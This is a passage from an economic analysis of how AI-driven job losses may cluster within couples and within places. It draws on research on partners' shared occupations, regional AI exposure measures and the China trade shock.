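Shore and Sinai found that home-owning couples who shared an occupation spent at least 2.1% more on their houses than similar couples in different occupations. They explain this by the cost of moving. A couple that loses one income usually stays in its house and cuts back on everything else, so the fear of a single loss is a reason to buy a cheaper house. A couple that loses both incomes would sell anyway. Higher correlation makes single losses rarer and double losses more common, which gives couples less reason to be cautious. They found no such effect among renters, who can move cheaply.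 On this evidence, a hardship forecast would be wrong to assume that couples with linked risks have saved more to compensate, at least about their housing.

### What earnings records add

Unemployment surveys miss couples who both keep working for less pay. Busch and colleagues compared changes in partners' annual earnings, after removing the effects of age and calendar year. In couples who shared an occupation or a sector, earnings tended to rise and fall together. In couples who worked in different sectors, a fall in one partner's earnings came on average with a slight rise in the other's. These differences held within age and income groups.

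The paper also reports that, across all two-earner couples, partners' earnings moved together more closely for losses than for gains. This is hard to reconcile with the previous result, since three-quarters of couples work in different sectors. The paper is also marked as an incomplete and preliminary draft, so the contrast between similar and dissimilar couples is the safer finding to rely on.

That contrast is sharpest among people whose earnings dropped to zero. Their partner's earnings also dropped to zero in about 22% of cases if the two worked in the same sector, and in 15% of cases if they did not. Both figures are too high to reflect joblessness alone. People stop earning when they retire or return to study, and couples often do these things together. One partner's job loss can also cause the other to stop earning. Mai (2026) found that displacement brings forward joint retirement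 among older couples, and that young wives without children often work less after a husband's layoff, particularly when both work in the same industry. Earnings records would show these as double losses, though the employer displaced only one person.

Busch and colleagues then measured how the losses affected household spending, which they estimated from income, taxes and changes in wealth. When earnings fell by more than about 10%, spending fell by roughly 10–14% of the proportional loss, and by more if the partners worked in the same sector. They also separated lasting changes in income from temporary ones, and found that lasting changes were about three times as strongly correlated between partners in the same occupation as between other partners. This is the worrying finding for AI, because a worker whose occupation shrinks doesn't expect the old wage to come back.

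US evidence points to much weaker links. Shore (2013), in *The Co-Movement of Couples' Incomes*, used 20,762 observations of married couples' yearly income changes from a panel survey that has followed American families since 1968. The correlation between husbands' and wives' changes was −0.2%, indistinguishable from zero. For lasting changes it was −2.6%, just distinguishable from zero, whereas shared job losses would tend to make it positive.

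Early in marriage, especially with young children at home, spouses' incomes moved in opposite directions, probably because one worked more when the other worked less. Later they moved together more. In a year when a husband's income rose or fell sharply, his wife's was also more likely than usual to rise or fall sharply, though not necessarily in the same direction. Shore confirmed this last pattern by randomly re-pairing husbands and wives many times and comparing the random pairs with the real couples.

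Large income changes that partners have at the same time include cases where one gets a big raise and the other is laid off, so they aren't all joint losses. Depending on the measure of income, between 28% and 90% of the overlap in large changes came from people with volatile incomes marrying each other. Better estimates of each person's risk would capture that part without adding any correlation between partners to the forecast.

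Shore's near-zero average correlation in partners' income changes is compatible with the positive correlations in unemployment. Income changes include decisions about hours, which partners coordinate to offset each other, while unemployment mostly doesn't reflect such decisions. A few couples with strongly linked jobs would also barely change the average across all couples. If 4% of couples had a correlation of 0.2 and the rest had none, the average would be 0.008.

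### What this adds to the national count

The same arithmetic limits how much shared occupations can affect a national forecast. If Shore and Sinai's rates applied to the 28.7 million two-earner couples in the 2000 census, and 3.1% of those couples shared a detailed occupation, as in their survey, both partners would become unemployed in about 405,000 couples a year. The figure would be about 268,000 if the partners' risks were independent.

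Of the 137,000 extra couples, only about 13,500 share an occupation. The other 123,500 come from the small correlation of 0.051 among the 97% of couples who don't. If same-occupation couples also had a correlation of 0.051, the national total would fall by only about 10,000, or 2.5%.

A wider definition raises the figure, but it stays small. Shore and Sinai got similar results when they compared couples by industry, where 9.1% of their couples worked in the same one. If the 12.8% of couples who share a broad occupation all had a correlation of 0.215, which is surely too high, joint unemployment would be about 13% higher than under the ordinary correlation. In the Danish data, removing all correlation between partners' income shocks lowered the spread of household incomes by about 5% in mid-life.

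A forecaster who wants only a national count of couples in which both partners lose their jobs can apply a correlation of about 0.05 to every couple and ignore occupations. Someone designing support for households needs to consider occupations, because when partners share one, both lose their jobs more than three times as often as they would if the losses were independent. An agency could identify many of these couples from its own records.

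### Whether partners share exposure to AI

AI could put both partners at risk in more couples than earlier automation did, which mostly threatened one partner. *Automation import competition and intra household labor supply*, a study of US census data, shows that the occupations most exposed to both robots and trade are predominantly male, so a factory worker's wife usually had a job that robots couldn't do. Generative AI applies to writing, analysis and clerical work, which both sexes do. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, found that exposure is higher in well-paid jobs that need more education, for men and women alike, and higher for women overall. The review *AI and jobs* (2025) identifies largely the same groups as most exposed.

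Education is the most likely reason for partners to lose their jobs together, since people strongly tend to have partners with similar education. In Denmark, couples in which both partners have a degree are about twice as common as they would be if people paired at random. A lawyer and an accountant share neither an occupation nor an employer, but AI can do a good deal of the work of both.

Office workers cluster within couples less than one might expect. The table below uses Hyatt's census figures for two-earner couples to compare the number in which both partners worked in the same broad group with the number expected by chance.

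| Broad occupation, 2000 | Share of men | Share of women | Couples with both in it | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 6.2% | 25.7% | 585,000 | 1.3 |
| Sales | 10.5% | 10.1% | 529,000 | 1.7 |
| Business and financial operations | 4.3% | 5.7% | 141,000 | 2.0 |
| Computer and mathematical | 3.3% | 1.8% | 93,000 | About 5 |

A quarter of the women did office support work, but only about 8% of those women had a partner who did it too, because few men did this work. Couples who both worked in computing were far more common than chance would suggest, but there were very few of them. These counts leave out mixed pairs, such as a payroll clerk who lives with a software developer. Kim, an economist at Korea University, has developed a method that weights couples by how similar their occupations are, so near matches also count. Applying it to AI exposure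 would probably show more clustering than the table does.

There are also reasons to expect little effect. Busch and colleagues found that the earnings of partners with the same level of education moved together hardly more than those of other couples, although the study used only two broad education groups and no shock in those years hit graduates in particular. Two people with the same exposure score may also encounter AI at different times. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed a representative sample of US workers and found that exposure scores explain some, but far from all, of the variation in who uses generative AI at work.

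An invented example shows how much shared exposure could add to joint job losses. Suppose a quarter of men and a quarter of women in two-earner couples hold exposed jobs, with a 5% yearly risk of displacement, and all other jobs have a 1% risk. If partners' exposure is unrelated, both hold exposed jobs in 6.25% of couples, and both lose their jobs in 0.04% of couples a year. If their exposure has a correlation of 0.2, both hold exposed jobs in 10% of couples, but the share who both lose their jobs rises only to 0.046% a year.

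Pairing has a bigger effect if exposed jobs are at risk in the same years. The average risk is still 5% if it is 2% in nine years out of ten and 32% in a year when adoption surges. Joint losses then average 0.09% of couples a year if partners pair up at random, and 0.13% if their exposure has a correlation of 0.2. The surge raises joint losses more than the pairing does, but the pairing now adds 40% instead of 15%.

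### Measuring both partners' exposure

No published study appears to have scored both partners in US couples for AI exposure and reported how closely the scores match. The nearest is a study that Kneebone and Holmes (2025) wrote for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers*. It used individual records from the Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey and found that more than 6 million highly exposed workers, a fifth of the total, live in lower-income households. It grouped workers by household income, so its figures don't show how many live with another exposed worker.

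A forecaster could answer the question with the same records, because the survey covers the occupation of everyone in a household.

1. Keep couples, married or cohabiting, in which both partners have jobs. Drop anyone whose occupation the Census Bureau filled in because the answer was missing, since a guess made without regard to the partner's job would make couples look less alike than they are.
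2. Give each partner the exposure score for their occupation. Dominski and Lee (2025) did this for individuals in another official survey, the Current Population Survey. Use one score for what AI could do and another for how much people use it, since the two rank clerical jobs very differently.
3. Calculate the correlation between partners' scores, and count the couples in which both are in the most exposed quarter of workers.
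4. Swap partners at random, as Shore did, and repeat step 3. Do this across the whole country, then only among couples in the same commuting zone (a group of counties that works as one local labour market), then only among those in the same zone with the same education. If the real couples look much more alike than the national swaps but little more than the local ones, the likeness comes from place, and a model that already has a regional factor shouldn't count it again.
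5. Convert the scores into yearly probabilities of displacement, allowing for age. Multiply the two probabilities within each couple and average the results. Then multiply the average probability for men by the average for women. The gap between the two answers is what shared exposure adds, before any common shock.
6. Add the correlation that remains between partners whose individual risks are known. The survey doesn't name employers, so assign a shared workplace at random to about 47% of couples in the same detailed occupation and 9% of the others, following Hyatt, and give those couples a higher correlation.

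The last step depends on unemployment data from the 1990s. The survey behind the Bureau of Labor Statistics' displacement figures could provide better data. It covers whole households, so a researcher could count the couples in which both partners reported losing a job in the same three years. About 4.4% of workers reported losing a job in 2023–25. If partners' job losses were independent, both partners would have lost jobs in about 30 of 15,000 two-earner couples. With an event correlation of 0.05, the number would be about 60. A researcher could probably distinguish these two cases with a single survey, but would need to pool many survey years to estimate the rate for couples who share an occupation.

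## Measuring how AI-exposed work clusters by place

Couples usually look for work in the same area, so a town with many AI-exposed jobs can put both partners at risk even if they do unrelated work. A forecaster can measure this clustering with public data on local jobs, but the result depends on the exposure score and the size of the area they choose.

### From occupations to a town's risk

Brookings and Digital Planet map AI exposure by weighting each occupation's score by its share of local jobs. Abilene's average score of 0.50, for example, is the sum of its workers' scores, 31,890.5, divided by its 63,940 workers. Its 50 chief executives, who score 0.63 each, contribute 31.5 to that sum.

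If the forecaster replaces the exposure scores with probabilities of displacement, the same sum gives an expected rate of job loss. The table below shows this calculation for two invented towns, 20 miles apart, with 10,000 workers each.

| Occupation group | Chance of displacement in five years | Workers, insurance town | Workers, factory town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and claims work | 12% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
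| Professional and technical | 8% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Factory work | 2% | 1,000 | 3,500 |
| Shops, care and trades | 1% | 4,000 | 4,500 |
| **Expected number displaced** | | **580 (5.8%)** | **315 (3.2%)** |

This method assumes that a claims clerk faces the same risk in both towns, whatever the clerk's age and however quickly local employers adopt AI. There is some evidence that job mix predicts adoption. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) built exposure scores for whole countries from the occupations of their workers, and found that a score 0.10 higher was associated with a 19-point higher rate of generative AI use. But rich countries have more office work and better access to AI, so income may explain part of that link.

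Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the jobs website, weights its scores by the jobs that employers in each metro advertise instead of the jobs people already hold. Its figures are therefore a better guide than current employment to where a drop in hiring would affect young people, but a worse guide to where layoffs would happen.

### Measuring concentration

The location quotient, the simplest measure of concentration, is an occupation's share of local jobs divided by its share of national jobs. If office and claims work makes up 15% of jobs nationally, the insurance town has a location quotient of 2 for that work and the factory town has one of 0.67. An occupation with a quotient of 2 may have thousands of local workers or only a dozen, so a forecaster also needs the head count.

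The Herfindahl index measures whether a place's exposure comes from a few industries or many. It is the sum of the squares of each industry's share of the total. If two industries each account for half of a state's exposure, the index is 0.5, and if ten industries account for a tenth each, it is 0.1. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) applied this measure to US states. Exposure in the Northeast comes mostly from finance and technology, while in the manufacturing states it is spread over logistics, production, administration and services. A slump in one industry would therefore do much more harm in a state with concentrated exposure than in one with the same average exposure spread over many industries.

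Neither measure shows how much exposure differs between places. To measure this, a forecaster can compare the most exposed places with the average place, or divide the standard deviation of exposure across places by its mean.

All of these measures depend on the size of the region. Combining the two invented towns gives an area with an expected loss of 4.5%, which describes neither town. Similarly, a single figure for Texas would hide the difference between Austin and San Antonio, which are about 80 miles apart. Digital Planet ranks Austin among the metros with the highest share of jobs at risk and San Antonio among the least affected of the 25 largest.

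Areas can also be too small to measure exposure well. Social Explorer, a data company that publishes an exposure index by county, warns that results by workplace become noisy where there are few jobs or employers. Many people also work outside the county they live in, so a resident of one county can lose a job in another. Commuting zones largely avoid this problem because most people who live in one also work there. They are the natural unit for studying how hard it is to find another job, while states are better for studying tax revenue.

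### What the current maps show

American cities do not differ very much in their broad exposure to AI. GlobeSt (2025), a property news site, used Brookings' figures to report that AI could affect at least half of the tasks of 43% of workers in San Jose and 31% in Las Vegas. The share varies more between counties. It is 40% or more in Manhattan and in the counties around San Jose and Seattle, and between 20% and 30% in some rural counties.

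Digital Planet's estimates of job losses differ more between places because they give extra weight to occupations such as programming. In its central case, 6.2% of jobs are vulnerable nationally and 11.3% in Washington, DC. Rankings by share and by number differ widely. San Jose, Washington, Durham and San Francisco are near the top by share, along with smaller university towns such as Boulder and Ann Arbor. New York has the most vulnerable jobs, more than 600,000, but they make up only about 7% of its 9 million jobs, barely above the national rate.

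Bhaskar Chakravorti, the Tufts dean behind the index, told Fortune (2026) that most of the losses are concentrated in a handful of metros. This is less alarming than it sounds, because Digital Planet expects four in ten of the lost jobs to be in California, Texas, New York, Florida and Illinois, which have about 37% of the US population.

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) estimates which exposed workers would cope best if they lost their jobs. Its adaptive capacity index covers 356 occupations and combines workers' savings, their age, how well their skills transfer to other occupations (especially growing ones), and how densely populated the areas they work in are. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity, such as software developers and lawyers. Another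 6.1 million, mostly in clerical occupations, are in the bottom quarter for capacity.

These 6.1 million workers make up 3.9% of employment in the average metro, and their share ranges from 2.4% to 6.9% across metros, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The share is high in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Frankfort, Kentucky, which have many administrative jobs. In a state capital, many of these clerks probably work for the state government, so a single decision to automate could affect most of them.

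The index gives each occupation one score, so a clerk in Laramie gets the same adaptive capacity score as a clerk in Chicago. The map therefore shows where vulnerable occupations are, but not how many vacancies a displaced clerk would find nearby.

AI exposure also correlates with how counties vote. In Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure*, 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, compared with about one in seven of all US counties. Bove (2026), in *AI is primarily a blue state problem*, reports that Brookings attributes this to occupational sorting, because Democrats tend to govern cities and cities have more office work. The vote is a result of the job mix, so it adds nothing to a forecast that already includes the job mix.

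The timing of adoption could also differ between places. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement*, scored 236 occupations in fields such as finance, law and administration for their exposure to AI agents, which carry out whole workflows instead of single tasks. They compared five technology centres: the San Francisco Bay Area, Seattle, Austin, Boston and New York. They project that in the Bay Area, 93.2% of the occupations will pass the threshold for moderate risk, a score of 0.35, by 2030.

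The differences between Gupta and Kumar's regions come from the adoption curves they assumed for each type of city, not from local jobs. Assumed adoption in 2030 reaches 0.91 in the Bay Area and 0.69 in New York, so each occupation's score in New York is about three-quarters of its Bay Area score. An occupation would need a Bay Area score of about 0.46 to pass the threshold in New York. The occupations they highlight, including credit analysts and judges, score only 0.43 to 0.47, so few would pass. The 93.2% figure is therefore very sensitive to the assumed curve. The time lag is still a useful idea, because if New York really runs 18 months behind the Bay Area, the two are less likely to have their worst year together.

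Cities are generally more exposed to AI than the countryside. *The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites an OECD estimate that about 32% of urban workers and 21% of rural workers in richer countries are exposed to generative AI. The paper proposes measuring AI exposure separately from exposure to older automation, because AI exposure follows office work and older automation follows routine production. Its own estimates come from an illustrative set of 120 regions, so they demonstrate the method and are not evidence about real places.

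Evidence on how AI adoption affects local employment covers only earlier kinds of AI. Huang (2024), an International Monetary Fund working paper, found that between 2010 and 2021 the share of people in work fell more in US commuting zones that adopted more AI. The losses were mainly in manufacturing and low-skill services and among middle-skill workers, groups that current exposure maps do not highlight. Forecasters should therefore not assume that job losses in a region will stay within its exposed occupations.

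### Unemployment claims in California

California now publishes monthly data that can test these maps. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) worked with the state's employment department to score new unemployment claims by the AI exposure of each claimant's previous occupation. They found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. The most exposed group made 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8% in 2017–19, but the increase was not statistically significant.

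In the San Francisco Bay Area, by contrast, claims from highly exposed occupations rose by more than 50% after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and remained higher than in the rest of the state. Monthly claims from Californians with a bachelor's degree who had worked in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 to more than 22,000 by July 2023, then fell to about 16,000 by May 2026.

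AI may not have caused the rise. The average AI exposure of Bay Area claimants began to increase several months before ChatGPT appeared, when technology companies were cutting back after hiring rapidly during the pandemic. Hyman and colleagues think those factors don't explain as well why claims were still high in 2025 and 2026, but they present the pattern as descriptive.

Unemployment claims data were tested on six large employers that had publicly attributed mass layoffs to AI. Claims from their workers had been running at about 100 a week and jumped in the week of the planned layoffs, mostly among people in exposed occupations. About 58% of those laid off claimed within ten weeks. The tracker can therefore detect a large layoff, but it misses many of the people affected, as well as the self-employed and those who have not worked long enough to qualify.

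The Bay Area figures matter for a forecast of joint losses whatever caused them, because exposed workers there lost jobs at the same time and the losses barely showed in the statewide figure. AI exposure and the technology industry's own cycle overlap in the region, so a regional factor based only on AI adoption would understate the Bay Area's risk. The tracker assigns claimants to one of 14 regions by home address, according to California EDD's guide to the data, so it suits a study of households better than one of employers.

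### Spread compared with the China shock

Rising imports from China in the 1990s and 2000s, known as the China shock, cost many American factory workers their jobs, and the losses were highly concentrated. Economic Innovation Group's *AI versus the China Shock* compares exposure to the China shock with exposure to AI. Between 1991 and 2007, 82% of US workers were in industries with no measured increase in Chinese competition, while about 5% were in industries, such as footwear and toys, where imports rose by at least 15 percentage points relative to output. The ten commuting zones most exposed to the China shock had 5.8 times the average zone's exposure, the next 40 had 3.2 times and the next 50 had 2.1 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI have only about 1.2 times the average.

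These figures can be turned into a correlation between workers in the same zone, if losses are proportional to exposure. Let c be the standard deviation of exposure across zones divided by its mean, and m the average rate of job loss. The formula for an uncertain rate then becomes

event correlation = c² × m / (1 − m).

Researchers usually divide the mainland US into 722 commuting zones. With those zones, the China shock figures imply a c of at least 0.87. AI's c is probably about 0.1 for broad exposure, given how close the top ten are to the average, but it could be 0.25 for a narrower measure such as Digital Planet's vulnerable jobs. The table assumes that 5% of workers lose their jobs in each case.

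| Pattern of losses | c | Event correlation, same zone | Chance that two workers both lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0 | 0 | 0.25% |
| AI, broad exposure | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.25% |
| AI, narrower measure | 0.25 | 0.003 | 0.27% |
| China shock | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.44% |

The last row is only approximate because the calculation counts every zone equally, whatever its size, but the gap is large. Knowing where people live would have greatly improved a forecast of joint losses from Chinese imports, but on current maps it adds little to a forecast of joint losses from AI. The remaining risk is that something unexpected hits one place, which an exposure map cannot show.

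### Why distant cities can share a risk

Software reaches offices in every city at about the same time, so a town's first losses depend more on its mix of jobs than on its location. Suppose a better claims-processing system doubles the risk for office and claims work in the two invented towns, from 12% to 24%. Expected job losses rise from 580 to 940 in the insurance town and from 315 to 435 in the factory town. A second insurance town a thousand miles away, with the same mix of jobs, would also have expected losses of 940.

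Real counties show the same contrast. Among those with at least 100,000 workers, San Francisco scores 121.6 on Social Explorer's index, Fairfax County in Virginia 121.0 and Manhattan 120.4. Merced County in California, a farming area that borders Silicon Valley, has the lowest score, 95.2.

Neighbouring towns are also linked because people commute between them and shop in both. If the insurance town loses 940 jobs, some shops in the factory town will lose customers. A model therefore needs to link distant places through occupations and nearby ones through local spending.

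Towns with different mixes of jobs can still have high job losses in the same years. If each occupation group's loss rate varies independently, with a standard deviation of half its average, the correlation between the two neighbouring towns' loss rates is about 0.9, because office and professional work is the riskiest work in both. The insurance town's rate varies more than twice as much as the other town's.

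### Two readings of a broad shock

The Economic Innovation Group expects AI to do less local damage than the China shock did. Exposed workers are more educated and better paid than the factory workers hurt by imports, and they live in places that usually recover faster. Large cities also have many kinds of employer, so a displaced analyst has other places to apply. This advantage is weaker in the Northeast, where exposure is concentrated in finance and technology.

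The even spread can also be bad news, because it leaves displaced workers fewer less-affected places to move to. Economic Innovation Group's broadest definition of AI exposure, in which AI could do at least half of a worker's tasks, covers about 27% of workers in the average zone, compared with about 5% for the China shock. The most exposed zones differ much less. If the ratio of 1.2 holds for that definition, about 32% of workers in the ten zones most exposed to AI are affected, compared with a little under 30% in the ten zones worst hit by Chinese imports. During the China shock, most of the country could absorb workers who left the factory towns, even if many never moved.

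Exposure to AI is a much weaker sign of job loss than exposure to Chinese imports was, so the two percentages do not imply similar losses. But if a large share of exposed jobs disappeared within a few years, a payroll clerk who moved from Springfield to Chicago would find employers there cutting the same jobs. Manning and colleagues similarly note that their index may be a poor guide when AI affects many related occupations at once, because it relies mostly on evidence from local layoffs.

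The Economic Innovation Group considers such a fast, broad shock unlikely, partly because building enough data centres takes time. It also argues that policy would work better against a national shock than it did against the China shock, because interest rates are set for the whole country and could do little for a few factory towns. Lower rates would help shops and builders that had lost customers, but would do much less for a clerk whose occupation was shrinking everywhere.

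## What the China trade shock shows about places hit all at once

For more than two decades, economists have followed the American factory towns hit by Chinese imports. Their studies offer a tested way to estimate each place's exposure to a national shock, and they show how long the damage lasted and who bore it. They also show how much researchers can overstate the certainty of their estimates when they treat places as independent.

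### Turning national imports into local exposure

In 1991 the United States imported $26 billion of goods from China. By 2007 the figure was $330 billion, in the same prices. Many of the goods were toys, shoes, clothes and furniture, which American factories made in particular places. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, used this to estimate what the imports did to jobs. They took the 722 commuting zones of the mainland United States and divided the national rise in imports among them according to where the competing American workers were:

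exposure of a zone = sum over industries of [(zone's workers in the industry ÷ US workers in the industry) × rise in US imports from China in that industry] ÷ all the zone's workers.

The result is the dollar value of new imports per local worker. Economists call this a shift-share measure because it combines national shifts with local shares. Digital Planet's estimates for towns have the same structure, with occupations in place of industries and job-loss rates in place of imports.

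Suppose two towns each have 10,000 workers, 2,000 of them in factories, and imports rise by $20,000 for every American furniture worker and $1,000 for every American food worker. One town has 1,500 furniture workers and 500 food workers, so its exposure is (1,500 × $20,000 + 500 × $1,000) ÷ 10,000, or $3,050 per worker. The other has 200 furniture workers and 1,800 food workers, so its exposure is $580 per worker. Among real zones, the share of local jobs in manufacturing explains less than a quarter of the variation in exposure, and most of the rest comes from differences in what the factories made.

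Imports can also rise because Americans want to buy more. A housing boom might increase both furniture imports and jobs in American furniture factories, which would make the imports look harmless. To isolate the increase caused by China's growing capacity to export, Autor and colleagues predicted each zone's exposure from Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If toy imports from China jump in all of them, the cause is probably in China. They also used local employment from ten years earlier, in case firms had already cut jobs in anticipation of the imports.

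This correction more than triples the estimated fall in manufacturing employment for each $1,000 of extra imports per worker over a decade, from 0.17% of the working-age population in a simple comparison of zones to 0.60%. One weakness of the method is that rich countries can have booms at the same time. When the researchers left out steel, glass and cement, which a shared housing boom would affect, the estimate was 0.57%. It was 0.68% without computers and 0.51% without clothing, footwear and textiles. They also found little sign that the zones China later hit hardest were already losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s.

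A researcher could try the same correction for AI, using adoption in other rich countries to predict adoption in each American occupation. The correction would fail if something else hit the same occupations in all of these countries, as the cutbacks at technology companies after the pandemic may have done.

### What the imports did to local work

The table shows the estimated effect of an extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, in percentage points of the working-age population. "Some college" covers anyone who completed at least a year of education after high school.

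| Working-age people who are | Everyone | Some college | No college |
|---|---|---|---|
| In manufacturing jobs | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
| In other jobs | −0.18 | +0.17 | −0.53 |
| Unemployed | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Neither working nor looking for work | +0.55 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

On these estimates, the furniture town's employment rate would fall by about 1.9 points more than the food town's. Three-quarters of the people who stopped working because of the imports weren't looking for work, so they didn't count as unemployed. A forecaster who checked only the unemployment rate would have missed most of the fall in employment.

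The "other jobs" row matters most for joint losses. Among people with no college education, employment fell almost as much outside manufacturing as within it. Autor and colleagues suggest that when factories cut jobs, local demand for construction, transport and retail fell too. A measure of exposure that counted only factory jobs would have missed nearly half of this group's losses. It would also have treated the job risks of a furniture worker and a spouse who works in a shop as unrelated.

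Average weekly earnings also fell, by about 0.8% for each $1,000 of imports per worker. The fall was in pay outside manufacturing. Average pay in manufacturing did not change measurably, perhaps because the better-paid workers kept their jobs.

Economists had expected displaced workers to move to other industries and regions, which would have spread the losses thinly. The 2013 study found no robust evidence that people left the exposed zones, although its estimates are too imprecise to rule out some movement.

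### Damage that outlasted the shock

China's share of US manufactured imports was 23.4% in 2010 and 23.6% in 2018, so Autor, Dorn and Hanson could test in *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) whether exposed zones recovered once the shock stopped growing. Employment rates in those zones had not recovered by 2019. The estimated loss of manufacturing jobs per unit of exposure grew by about 30% between 2007 and 2015 and had shrunk only slightly by 2019.

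Over the whole period, Autor and colleagues estimate that Chinese competition reduced manufacturing employment by 1.54% of the working-age population, which is 55% of the actual fall. About 86% of that loss appeared as a lower overall employment rate. This figure is the midpoint of 97% from regional accounts, which count jobs, and 74% from household surveys, which count people with jobs.

The damage was worst in zones with few graduates and a narrow range of industries. Of the 38 zones with the largest predicted falls in employment, 33 had more than a quarter of their jobs in manufacturing in 2000, and in 33, college graduates made up less than a fifth of the working-age population. Research reviewed in the 2021 study also found that losses spread to suppliers. When furniture factories closed, the makers of plywood, screws and glue lost customers. Suppliers often locate near the firms they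 sell to, so these losses could fall in the same places.

Some people left, mainly immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39. In a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure, the number of residents aged 25 to 39 fell by about four percentage points more than in a zone at the 25th percentile. Older workers, who were more likely to have spent years in the factories, mostly stayed.

### When a place recovers and its workers do not

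The studies from 2013 and 2021 measured places, so they could not follow individual workers. In *Places versus People*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) followed individuals from 2000 to 2019 by linking the payroll records that employers in 43 states file for unemployment insurance to census and tax data. They compared zones with different levels of exposure. The table applies their results to a zone that had 100,000 working-age residents in 2000 and exposure one standard deviation above average.

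| Difference by 2019 from a zone with average exposure | |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −1,380 |
| Other jobs | +3,490 |
| All jobs | +2,110 |
| Extra workers who moved from manufacturing to other local jobs, net | 200 |
| Employment rate | −1.0 percentage point |

A forecaster who counted only jobs would conclude that the zone did better than average, but all of that gain came after 2010. In the first decade, new jobs outside manufacturing replaced only about 60% of the factory jobs lost.

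The number of jobs could rise while the employment rate fell because the working-age population grew faster. If 70,000 of the zone's 100,000 working-age residents would otherwise have had jobs, the table implies 72,110 jobs and an employment rate of 69%, which means the zone would have about 104,500 working-age residents.

Most of the new jobs were in health care, education, shops and restaurants. Most were filled by people who had been under 18 in 2000 and immigrants taking their first recorded job in the United States. More than 95% of the net gain went to college graduates, but 62% of it was in jobs whose pay, adjusted for inflation, would have been in the bottom third of earnings in 2000.

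Autor and colleagues also followed people who worked in manufacturing in 2000. For each standard deviation of exposure, the share still in local manufacturing by 2019 was 1.2 percentage points lower, the share in other local jobs was 2.5 points higher, and the share who had taken a job in another zone was 1.6 points lower. Their employment rate fell by almost one point in the first decade and had mostly recovered by 2019, but their earnings had not. Workers who started in the bottom or middle third of earners were less likely to reach the top third, and those who started in the middle were more likely to drop to the bottom. Middle earners' chances of reaching the top third fell even if they kept a local factory job.

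More than half of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment came from young people who never took factory jobs. The gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in AI-exposed jobs also opened largely because fewer young people started in them.

The 2021 study found, if anything, fewer working-age people, especially immigrants, in exposed zones, while the 2025 study implies more. The studies used different records, and the 2021 study adjusted for each zone's population growth in earlier decades, while the 2025 study adjusted only for region and manufacturing's share of jobs. Both studies found the low employment rate, so that result is firmer than the size of the later jobs boom.

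A model of AI displacement therefore needs to track displaced workers separately from the towns where they lost their jobs. The China shock gives little support for assuming that each new local job employs one displaced worker. The extra moves from factories into other local work equalled about one in seven of the manufacturing jobs lost, and only 6% of the jobs gained elsewhere in the local economy. Many displaced workers also found work in another factory, so one in seven is not the share who found work. A forecast of a town's total wages can count all the new jobs, but a forecast of household hardship should assume that most of them go to other people.

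### The dispute over jobs gained elsewhere

The economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors have challenged the view that local job losses lasted, finding that zones facing more Chinese competition also gained more jobs outside manufacturing. In 2021, Autor and colleagues could not reproduce that result. They did confirm another of Bloom's findings, that losses lasted in zones with few graduates, while zones with many graduates eventually gained more jobs than they had lost.

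Chinese imports shifted employment from manufacturing to other jobs between 1997 and 2007, and Bloom and co-authors later estimated that about 40% of this shift took place within the same firms. A company might close a factory in one region and expand its design or sales offices in another. Autor and colleagues replied in 2025 that manufacturing workers in exposed zones seldom moved to another sector, in their own zone or elsewhere. The firms must therefore have filled most of the new jobs with other people.

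The two sides now agree more than they did, since the 2025 study also found large job gains outside manufacturing in exposed zones, though only after 2010. The reply is persuasive for a forecast of hardship, because a new office job in another state does not replace a laid-off machinist's income. Bloom's findings matter more for a forecast of national employment, which depends on how many jobs there are, not who holds them.

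The method also cannot measure the national effect by itself because, like the studies of AI and employment, it misses anything that affected every place equally, such as lower prices. Bertrand (2021), commenting on the 2021 study, distinguishes China's role in the national decline of manufacturing from the lasting damage to the communities hit hardest. Doubts about China's role in the national decline do not weaken the evidence of lasting local damage.

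Models of the whole economy generally show that the United States gained slightly from trade with China. But according to the 2021 study, standard models produce only about a quarter of the regional variation in income changes found in local data. Even with generous estimates of how much cheaper goods became, average real incomes fell in many zones. A forecast of the China shock from such a model could have been roughly right about the national average but greatly understated the differences between regions.

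### Why similar towns are not independent evidence

A study of local exposure across 722 commuting zones has less independent data than that number suggests. A furniture town in North Carolina and another in Mississippi that face the same rise in imports also share every other influence on the furniture industry, such as new machinery, changing tastes and the pace of housebuilding. In a statistical analysis of imports, these influences end up in the error, the part of each town's result that the analysis doesn't explain. The two towns' errors therefore move together, even though the towns are hundreds of miles apart. The usual methods assume that errors are independent across zones or, at most, related within the same state.

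Adão, Kolesár and Morales (2018), in *Shift-Share Designs*, measured how much this matters with a placebo test. They kept the actual changes in employment and wages in the 722 zones between 2000 and 2007, and the actual 1990 shares of local jobs in 396 manufacturing industries, but replaced the real industry shocks with random numbers. They then calculated each zone's exposure to the fake shocks and tested whether it affected local jobs and pay, repeating the process 30,000 times. Since the shocks were invented, the true effect was always zero, and a test at the 5% significance level should have found an effect about 5% of the time.

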